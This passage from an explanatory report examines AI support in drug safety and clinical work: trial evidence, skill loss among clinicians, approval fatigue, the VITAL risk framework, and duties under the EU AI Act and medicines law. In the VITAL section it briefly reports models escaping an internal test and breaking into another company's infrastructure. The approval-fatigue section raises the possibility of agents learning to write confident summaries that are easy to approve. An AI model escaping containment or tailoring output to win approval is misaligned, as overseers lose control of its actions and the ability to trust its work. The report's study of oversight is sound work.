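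*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, this time measuring patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a small effect hard to detect.

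Independent reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. A better plan may take longer than two weeks to affect a patient's health, and many patients with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does. Penda's care was also fairly good already, so clinics with lower standards might benefit more.

An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. The other 716 must include at least 289 partial responses, because clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases. As with the edited replies to patients, following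 only part of the advice doesn't prove that the clinician dealt with the problem.

### What the successful designs share

In PRAIM and at Penda, the radiologist or clinician formed a view first, and the software then checked it and flagged possible errors. MASAI did this in part, by showing the software's marks only after a first reading. In most planted-error experiments, by contrast, people saw the system's answer first. When software that checks a person's work fails to raise an alert, the person's original judgement still stands.

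This order doesn't remove the system's influence. Radiologists in PRAIM could see the "normal" tag before they read an examination, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. Spending less time is sensible if the tag is right, but it leaves less protection when the tag is wrong.

**A narrow task** probably helps. Screening involves one question, and the AI was trained on many thousands of examples with known answers. AI Consult has to deal with almost any illness, and the evidence that it helps patients is weaker. But a narrow task isn't enough. The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings in the mammography experiment were also assessing breast images, and the hotel review task only required choosing between genuine and fake.

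**Complementary errors** matter more directly. A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong, and if people can recognise when that is. PRAIM provides evidence of both. The software pointed out cancers that a radiologist had missed, and the radiologists rejected about half of its alerts. Of the women they recalled because of an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all the women recalled in the study. Only the first condition held for the hotel reviews. The AI could have corrected many mistakes, but people were too poor at the task to know when to trust it.

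**When outcomes become known**, an organisation can find out whether the arrangement works. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and a cancer registry eventually reveals many of the cases that screening missed. Penda had no such clear answer for most patients, but it knew within days whether clinicians had acted on its alerts, which was enough to improve the tool and the coaching. This information is only a substitute for patient outcomes. In the later trial, notes and plans improved, but treatment failure did not measurably differ.

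The evidence that **active support** helps is plausible but weaker. Results at Penda improved after the coaching began, but by then clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool, and the software had become faster. Penda did not randomly choose who received coaching, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. Pressuring clinicians to clear red alerts could also backfire, since some alerts are wrong. A manager who tracks unresolved alerts should therefore have experts check a sample of the alerts that clinicians followed.

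### What this means for drug safety

The drug safety systems described earlier have much less evidence of this kind. The extraction and causality studies in the CIOMS report, for example, did not test whether people using AI produce more accurate records or make better judgements than people without it.

A department could use the safety-net design for its triage. A case handler would label each of the 10,000 reports, and the system would raise an alert only if it classified a report as serious and the handler did not. Suppose the handlers miss 100 of the 2,000 serious reports, and the system flags 60 of those but also raises about 400 false alarms. If the handlers accept half of the correct alerts, they catch 30 more serious reports a month, and taking a second look at all the alerts adds about 15 hours of work. They still have to read all 10,000 reports first, which takes about 333 hours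 at two minutes each, so the arrangement improves quality but doesn't save any work.

MASAI saved work by using one reader instead of two for most examinations, but a person still read every examination. It is therefore a reasonable precedent for a department that now has two people check every case report and wants to keep the second check only for the riskiest tenth. It does not support leaving non-serious reports unread. The nearest evidence for that is PRAIM's calculation about unread examinations, but screening programmes can use cancer registries to find the cancers they missed.

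Signal detection only partly fits the pattern. With vigiRank, the task is narrow and assessors still make the decisions. Researchers can test it in real use by comparing its positive predictive value with that of an older method. A higher value would mean that assessors waste less time on false alarms, but it would not measure how many signals vigiRank missed. It may also take years to confirm that a medicine causes a rare reaction.

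Checking extracted data against a letter is a better match. Each field requires a narrow judgment, the answer is usually in the letter, and an auditor can settle a disagreement the same day. A department could randomly assign incoming letters to handlers who start with pre-filled fields or handlers who start with an empty form, then have an expert compare both sets of records with the letters. This trial would cost far less than MASAI and would measure both errors and time spent.

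Even a good result would apply only to the arrangement tested. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one product, with its own rules about who could read alone. In PRAIM, the vendor updated the AI models three times during the study, so the result is an average over several versions. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment because models change quickly. If a screening programme adopted MASAI's rules and later let the software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a radiologist, that would be use drift. MASAI's count of 82 interval cancers could not then be used to estimate how many cancers the programme would miss.

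## What happens as staff lose practice and AI takes over more steps?

Every check described so far needs people who can recognise a wrong answer. Most of them learned to do this by doing the work themselves, and that practice disappears when a system takes over the work. Some systems now carry out several steps in a row, so reviewers also have to judge results that depend on steps they did not see.

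### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

This happens because the system handles the ordinary cases and leaves people the ones it cannot handle, which are rare and often difficult. In the triage example, two case handlers who label all 10,000 reports each decide about 1,000 serious reports a month. If the system does the labelling and the handlers split the reports it labels non-serious, each sees about 20 serious reports a month among 3,800 others, and those 20 are the ones that were hardest for the system to recognise.

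We can predict the direction of the change from Bainbridge's argument, but not its size or speed. For example, someone who hasn't coded a medicine for years may still recognise a hospital admission at once. The best-known attempt to measure loss of skill in medicine was in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera.

### Did AI make Polish endoscopists worse?

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that installed AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same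 doctors worked both with and without it.

The study compared roughly the three months before the centres started using AI with the three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
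| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms. Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025).

However, the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment divided patients into only these two age groups, so it could miss age differences within them. But the later group also included more men, who have more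 adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate.

Detection with AI on was also lower than expected, at 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software increased detection by about 20%, which would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%. Healthier patients or busier doctors, for example, may have lowered detection on all days. The researchers suggest instead that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, which would mean that trials comparing days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

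Much of the fall came from a few people. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%. A group with an unusually high rate in one period tends to move closer to the average in the next, even if nobody's ability changes. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with high rates.

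Budzyń and colleagues propose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Even if AI caused the fall, doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Lapses of attention could harm patients as much as lost skill, but a refresher course would do little to prevent them.

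The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill from using AI. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm over 5,013 colonoscopies.

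| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

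The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a drug safety department that uses AI every day. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the better doctors improved. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

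### Who will judge the output in ten years?

CIOMS expects AI to make some drug safety jobs obsolete, reducing the size, diversity and experience of the workforce, much as moving work to another country does. It also expects the remaining staff to spend more time on complex scientific questions and on overseeing AI. But people usually prepare for complex cases by working on simple ones, which AI takes over first.

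If a department has 20 people who learned to process letters by hand and 10% of them leave each year, about seven will remain after ten years. The people who replace those who left may only have corrected forms that software filled in. Mitchell and colleagues worry that such beginners never acquire the skills they need to judge the software's output. Nobody has measured whether this happens in drug safety. Some newcomers may learn well by checking the software's work, especially if they see enough mistakes.

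The department needs experienced people both for daily review and to supply the reference labels for every audit and every test of a new model. If their judgement declines, the department loses the standard it measures the system against.

Staff also have to take over when the system fails. CIOMS wants organisations to include critical AI components in their business continuity plans. In the extraction trial described earlier, pre-filled fields saved 39% of the time per case. A department that cut its staff by the same proportion could process only about 61% of its cases during an outage, even if everyone still worked by hand as fast as before.

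Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff rotate between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and regularly do the work without AI. They base this advice on earlier research but do not test it. The Polish study is a reason for caution. Its doctors were in effect already rotating, since they did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. Either AI did not cause the fall, or this much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A proper test would randomly assign some staff to rotate and others to use AI all the time, then compare their unaided work.

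Regular unaided work keeps staff in practice and also produces labels that the system has not influenced, which the department can use to check the system. If staff processed a random 5% of the 10,000 monthly cases by hand, and each took 20 minutes longer, the department would need about 167 more staff hours a month.

Competence tests can reveal a decline in skill but do not reverse it. Suppose each handler labels 100 old reports without AI twice a year, half of them serious. For a handler who recognises 90% of the serious ones, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so one poor result is weak evidence of decline. For ten handlers together, the margin is less than three points. A department can therefore detect a decline across the team long before it can tell which members are getting worse. It should start testing before the system arrives so that it has a baseline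 for comparison.

The airport experiment described earlier supports short periods of practice with immediate feedback, but it did not follow the screeners for months or years. No good evidence yet shows that any of these measures preserves the skills of people who check AI in drug safety.

### How one misread name passes through four steps

A department may connect several tasks so that one system receives a letter, codes it, queries the database and drafts the case. Suppose the pharmacist's letter about the woman who fainted is a poor scan, and the system misreads the name of her new blood pressure tablet as that of an older heart medicine.

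| Step | Task | Result after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Extract the facts from the letter | The form names the older medicine |
| Coding | Convert names to standard codes | The code is correct for the older medicine |
| Querying | Look up product information and earlier cases | Fainting is a listed reaction, with 60 earlier reports |
| Drafting | Summarise and propose an assessment | The draft describes a known reaction and proposes no further investigation |

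Only the first step, which misread the medicine's name, went wrong. The later steps worked correctly on the wrong medicine, which made the mistake harder to notice. The person who approves the draft can find fainting in the product information and confirm the 60 earlier reports. Both seem to support the draft independently, but they depend on the same misread name, so the error is visible only in the original letter.

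The approver still sends the case to the regulator on time, but the case is recorded under the wrong medicine. The new tablet's product information does not mention fainting, and the database has only two reports of fainting in people taking it. A third might have prompted an assessor to read them together.

A chain also has more opportunities for error. If each of the four steps is right 98% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all four are right in about 92% of cases (0.98⁴), which leaves roughly 780 of 10,000 cases with at least one mistake. Fewer cases could end up with a mistake if later steps correct earlier ones. For systems made up of several AI agents, CIOMS warns that failures can cascade from one agent to another.

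### Approval fatigue

One remedy is to have a person approve every step. For 10,000 cases a month with four steps each, that means 40,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they take 333 hours, which is enough time to spend two minutes reading each original report. Staff who have less time than that will have to spend less than 30 seconds on each approval.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this "approval fatigue" is part of a larger problem with AI agents. An agent can act in ways that nobody tested, so someone has to supervise it while it works. But it produces plans, searches and messages faster than a person can read them, so the supervisor loses track of what it is doing and, over time, loses the skills needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them,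 it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Experiments, including the studies of doctors and students, show that people accept wrong output and are influenced by answers they see first. For fatigue among people who supervise agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts, which suggest that the problem exists but don't show how many errors it causes. They also cite brain recordings that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't show that these people had become worse at writing without the model, let alone at supervising one.

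The claim about long-term loss of skill has the same weaknesses as the colonoscopy evidence. The paper presents the feedback loop between tired reviewers and AI training as a hypothesis and reports no experiment of its own. A critic could object that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents, while an agent asks people to authorise actions. That difference is real, but only measurements over time can show whether people adapt.

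Departments can look for signs of fatigue in their own records. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, Brice Dreamer, a consultant to drug manufacturers, says that a correction rate of zero or a sudden drop in review time deserves attention. Either could mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar measures, but warn that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and that staff may change how they work just to meet the target. A reviewer who knows that managers track review time can leave a report open while doing something else.

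They also suggest requiring approval only for actions that need human judgement, and presenting related actions together. In the example, the system could show the letter, the extracted facts and the codes on one screen, so that a person makes one careful decision instead of three quick ones.

### VITAL: testing the human review

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a method for testing AI agents in drug development. Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or the chip maker NVIDIA. They treat human review as a safety control that an organisation has to test along with the software, and they rate the system's risk before accounting for any review. A department therefore can't call a system low-risk just because someone signs off its output.

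The risk score is

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact)

*A* runs from 1, for a system that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers increase the score if an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. A system that files case reports within fixed limits would have an *A* of 7. With 1.25 for each multiplier, it scores 13.7, which counts as high risk. If the assessor considers filing safety-critical, the patient multiplier becomes 3 and the score 32.8, and a separate rule moves the system up two categories to the top one, "critical". The researchers call the numbers illustrative. When they tried a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four examples dropped a category.

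They also want organisations to rate what a system could do if its controls failed. As an example, they cite OpenAI's report that its models escaped an internal test through an unknown software flaw and broke into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. By the same reasoning, a drafting tool whose login lets it alter the safety database is riskier than its intended use suggests.

**Where approval points go** depends on which errors a person can still see and stop. In one example, a system plans and carries out a study of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. People approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that someone reviewing at a late stage may miss an earlier omission if the screen does not show it, while approving early gives little control over what the system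 does next. In the case of the woman who fainted, someone should compare the medicine's name with the letter before the system queries the database. Someone should also check the finished case before it goes to the regulator, because the drafting step could still leave out the night in hospital.

The log should let an investigator reconstruct the whole run. It records who or what started the task, the instructions, the sources, each intermediate plan, every use of another program and its result, errors and retries, the model version, the output, the reviewer's actions and what happened afterwards. An investigator could then trace the wrong medicine back to the scanned letter and look for other cases with the same misreading. But a log doesn't prevent the error, and few approvers would have time to read it for every case.

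Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm, so a signature alone does not prove that review works. Tests should show whether people can still see and challenge a failure at the point where they are supposed to intervene. A department could test this by planting 100 misread medicine names at the receiving step and letting the system finish each case. If approvers caught 70 when they saw the letter beside the extracted facts but only 10 when they saw the finished draft, the final approval would not be an adequate control for this error. A test that planted obvious mistakes in the draft would not reveal this problem.

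The researchers developed VITAL from a review of 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts. They applied it to four tasks in planning and running clinical trials, none of them in drug safety. They found failures that a plausible final answer could hide, but did not measure whether organisations that use VITAL catch more errors. It is also not known whether two assessors would give the same system the same rating.

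### When more autonomy makes sense

Reviewers also make mistakes, so adding one can make a good system worse. Suppose software chooses the wrong code for a medicine in ten of 10,000 cases. A reviewer corrects seven of these but wrongly changes one in every 1,000 correct codes, which adds ten new errors. The department pays for the review and ends up with 13 wrong codes instead of ten. In the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than the people were.

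CIOMS repeats the sensible principle that experts should leave machines the work they do well and keep the work that experts can do well but machines would do badly. It expects human oversight to become less relevant in some situations, as AI surpasses people at reviewing data and regulating its own processes. For some very complex or risky uses, it expects that even a human in the loop may not be enough and people will need new tools to supervise the system. AI can therefore become more autonomous while oversight improves, if software checks the details and people investigate the cases where something looks wrong.

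Concern about lost skill does not justify keeping every manual task. If software codes medicines more accurately than people, it matters little that fewer people can do it quickly. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and withholding it to protect their skills would have left more of their patients' polyps undetected.

The case for autonomy is strongest for a narrow step with a measured error rate, where the department can undo a mistake before it reaches a regulator or affects a patient. Coding a medicine can meet these conditions, because the original name stays in the record and someone can recode the case. The case for autonomy is much weaker for dismissing a possible signal, since the department may not learn of a mistake for years. The error rate for coding doesn't include mistakes made in the receiving step before it, so the department has to test the whole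 chain before removing an approval. If it lets coding run without review, it still needs a few people who can code by hand to label the random sample that shows whether the software is still accurate.

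## What do regulators require when a use changes?

Suppose a drug company tested its triage system on English case reports from doctors, and now wants it to read chats in which patients describe their symptoms in Spanish. The company can usually open this new channel without a regulator's permission, but it still has legal duties, which depend mostly on whether the system sorts reports about medicines or helps to diagnose and treat patients. Most of what regulators have published about AI in medicines is non-binding guidance, but companies must still follow older laws that never mention AI.

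### What medicines law already requires

The EU's drug safety law applies whether a person or a program sorts the reports of suspected drug reactions. Directive 2001/83/EC requires the company that holds a medicine's licence to record every suspected reaction it learns of, from patients as well as doctors, and to submit the reports within the 15- and 90-day deadlines. The company must also audit its pharmacovigilance system regularly and correct the faults it finds.

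Each company must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU and sets up and maintains the company's pharmacovigilance system. Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to give this person enough authority to influence how that system works. The company must also keep a master file that describes the computer systems it uses to collect and report safety information and contains an assessment of whether they are fit for purpose. If a computer system was assessed on doctors' letters in English and is now used on patients' chats in Spanish, the company has to extend the assessment to cover the chats. The qualified person can insist on this only if someone tells them about the new use.

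The EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices explain how to meet these duties. Inspectors judge companies by them, although they are not legislation. Companies should validate or otherwise check equipment critical to drug safety work. For websites and other digital channels that a company runs, the reporting deadline counts from the day the patient posted the message. If a serious report in Spanish is misclassified as non-serious for three weeks, it is already late when someone notices the error.

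Britain kept similar duties after leaving the EU, including the requirement for a qualified person. US law has no such role, but it requires written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects. It also gives companies 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A system that wrongly treats a reaction as listed in the product information can therefore delay a US report, even if it labels the case serious.

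### Guidance on AI in medicines

The EMA's September 2024 reflection paper on AI in the lifecycle of medicines is stricter about late-stage clinical trials than about pharmacovigilance. A model should not keep learning during a late-stage trial, but one used in pharmacovigilance may learn from new reports. The company remains responsible for validating the model, monitoring and documenting its performance, and including it in the pharmacovigilance system.

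In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for AI across the whole life of a medicine, as Bryant (2026) notes in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?* The principles include a clear context of use and continued monitoring after launch, but they are too general to determine how many Spanish-language chats a company should test.

Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, the source of the risk matrix described earlier, a company rates the model's risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If the model or its inputs change later, the company may have to repeat some of these steps.

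The draft guidance covers safety monitoring after approval, but excludes tools that save work without affecting patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A triage system saves work but can also delay a serious report, so a company would struggle to argue that the system is excluded. Even the final version of the guidance would not be binding.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is binding, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general date of 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

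| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market before these dates. In general, the duties apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly. A company could therefore argue that sending Spanish chats to unchanged software does not end the grace period.

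The act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A drug company that builds and uses its own system is both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight has to address foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, if a triage tool isn't intended for Spanish but accepts it without an error message, the vendor can probably foresee that use. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since some physicians accepted faulty advice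 even after a 20-hour course on AI.

Under *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions for use and appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on that list, though a reviewer who has 30 seconds per report arguably lacks support. A deployer who controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If using the system as instructed may present a risk, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The deployer must immediately report any serious incident, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

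Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Much of this data has to come from deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system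 was assessed. A substantially modified system must be assessed again. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

The boundary is clearest when a company builds a new product. If it connects a general-purpose language model to a program that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The boundary is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary AI office assistant to summarise applicants' CVs and then do the ranking themselves. Schnurr points out that the assistant has no assessed purpose to compare this use with, and that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

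He also suggests that the Commission's future guidance cover changes to human oversight, as well as to models, prompts and safeguards. Under that approach, a deployer that stopped reviewing a high-risk system's output might be substantially modifying the system, even if it changed no software.

The Omnibus also specifies the help that the original provider owes a new one: technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and the access needed for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose tools therefore have a reason to include such a prohibition, and a customer who ignored it would have to assess the system without the vendor's help.

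### Are drug safety tools high-risk?

Most of these duties apply to a drug safety tool only if it is high-risk, and the act does not list pharmacovigilance as a high-risk use. The tool could still be high-risk in two ways.

One way a tool can be high-risk is through the product safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices but not those on medicines. The tool must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude tools used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, without a bearing on safety, but the definition includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An error by a drug company's internal triage system could endanger patients, but such a system is not normally part of a medical device, so it probably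 isn't high-risk by this route.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include emergency healthcare triage of patients, so a chat system that decided which callers needed an ambulance might be high-risk even if its sorting of case reports was not. They also include monitoring and evaluating employees' performance, so an AI system that scored a company's reviewers by speed and catch rate could be high-risk while the system they were checking was not. A provider can sometimes avoid the classification by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment, but an authority can reject that conclusion.

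What regulators require depends on what the system does, and can change when staff give it a new job. The European Commission has drafted three sets of guidelines, with examples it does not consider exhaustive, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, argues that the AI Act exempts AI used solely for medicines research and development. Inside Privacy's *EFPIA issues statement on application of the AI Act* reports that EFPIA also considers other AI used in this work generally not high-risk. The research exemption would be harder to claim for a system that triages case reports after a medicine is approved, because processing those reports is a continuing legal duty rather than research.

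Two other duties apply more widely. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before the Omnibus they had to ensure it. If software itself answers patients in a chat, the patients must generally be told that they are talking to a machine.

### When the tool is a medical device

Software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating patients may be a medical device. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that EU device law and the AI Act are separate frameworks, and that a medical device with AI may have to meet both. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU study they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the act, though the Omnibus has since given hospitals more time.

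In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has allowed an exception if the FDA has already authorised the change as part of a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update. For example, a plan might let the maker of a head-scan tool retrain it for a new scanner and release the update if sensitivity stays above an agreed level.

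Such a plan covers changes the manufacturer has planned within the device's intended use. It would not cover a hospital that starts relying on an adult tool for children. A manufacturer that wanted to add children to the intended use would usually need a new review because they are a new patient population.

The AI Act similarly allows for high-risk systems that keep learning after launch: changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But Schnurr gives a hypothetical example of a planned update that causes problems in other systems. A hospital's system for estimating surgical risk passes its scores to an anaesthesia system and to another that watches for deterioration on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the first system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The other two now receive scores outside the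 range their makers tested and may perform worse, although nobody has modified them. The combination can become less safe even when each vendor follows its own change plan, so someone at the hospital has to test the three systems together.

If a device fails, the manufacturer has the main duty to report it:

| Place | Who must report | Usual deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturer | 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
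| Great Britain | Manufacturer | The same, since June 2025 |
| US | Manufacturer | 30 days for a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction; 5 working days for some urgent cases |
| US | Hospitals and similar facilities | 10 working days for a death or serious injury |

US hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The AI Act has its own incident reporting requirement for high-risk systems, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so manufacturers do not have to report the same injury twice.

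These rules do not cover misuse consistently. In the case of the child's head scan, the adult tool worked as its maker intended. The US definition of a reportable event includes user error. The EU definition covers inadequate information from the manufacturer and errors caused by a device's design, so a hospital's decision to put children and adults on the same list might not qualify. The manufacturer could then learn of the problem only if the hospital chose to report it.

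### Who must do what about the Spanish chats

The triage system's new use changes the language, the reporter and the style of writing. Suppose the system finds only 60% of the serious reports in the Spanish chats, as in the earlier chat example. If the chats contain 100 serious reports a month, 40 will join the slower queue, and the company breaks EU medicines law each time one of them misses the 15-day deadline. It cannot excuse the delay by blaming the vendor that built the system or the reviewer who approved the label.

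| Rules | Force | Who should act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU medicines law | Binding now | The company reassesses the system's fitness and updates the master file; the qualified person makes sure that the process still works |
| US medicines law | Binding now | The company follows written procedures that cover the chats, and reports serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days |
| EMA paper, joint principles and FDA draft | Guidance | The company revises the context of use, tests the system on Spanish chats and monitors them |
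| AI Act, if the system is not high-risk | Binding now | The company supports staff training; if software answers the patients, they generally need to know this |
| AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer checks the instructions and the input data; it may become the provider |
| Device law | Binding only if the system is a device | The manufacturer obtains any necessary review and reports serious incidents |

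None of these rules specifies how many chats to test, so the company has to set the number through its own change control. It will need Spanish-speaking staff to label the trial chats and to read every chat until the system is good enough. The chats contain health information, so the company also has to check its duties under data protection law.

If the system were high-risk and its instructions limited it to doctors' reports in English, the company would probably breach Article 26 by using it on Spanish chats. It is less clear whether the company would become the provider under Article 25. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which a retailer buys a recruitment system that has passed its assessment for entry-level jobs and then uses it for all jobs. The new use stays within the same Annex III category but affects more people, and the act does not specify how large such an expansion must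 be to make the retailer the provider.

The legal position could change if the company used the software to answer patients. A patient who reports fainting after taking a new tablet might ask whether to take the next one. If the company intends the software to give individual advice on such questions, the software may be a medical device. The company's drug safety department would then need to involve colleagues who know device law before launch, even if it regarded the advice as a small addition to the chat.

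### Do oversight rules protect patients or shift the blame?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two main flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to its human reviewers instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough to use. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green adds that overseers often have many cases to review and little time.

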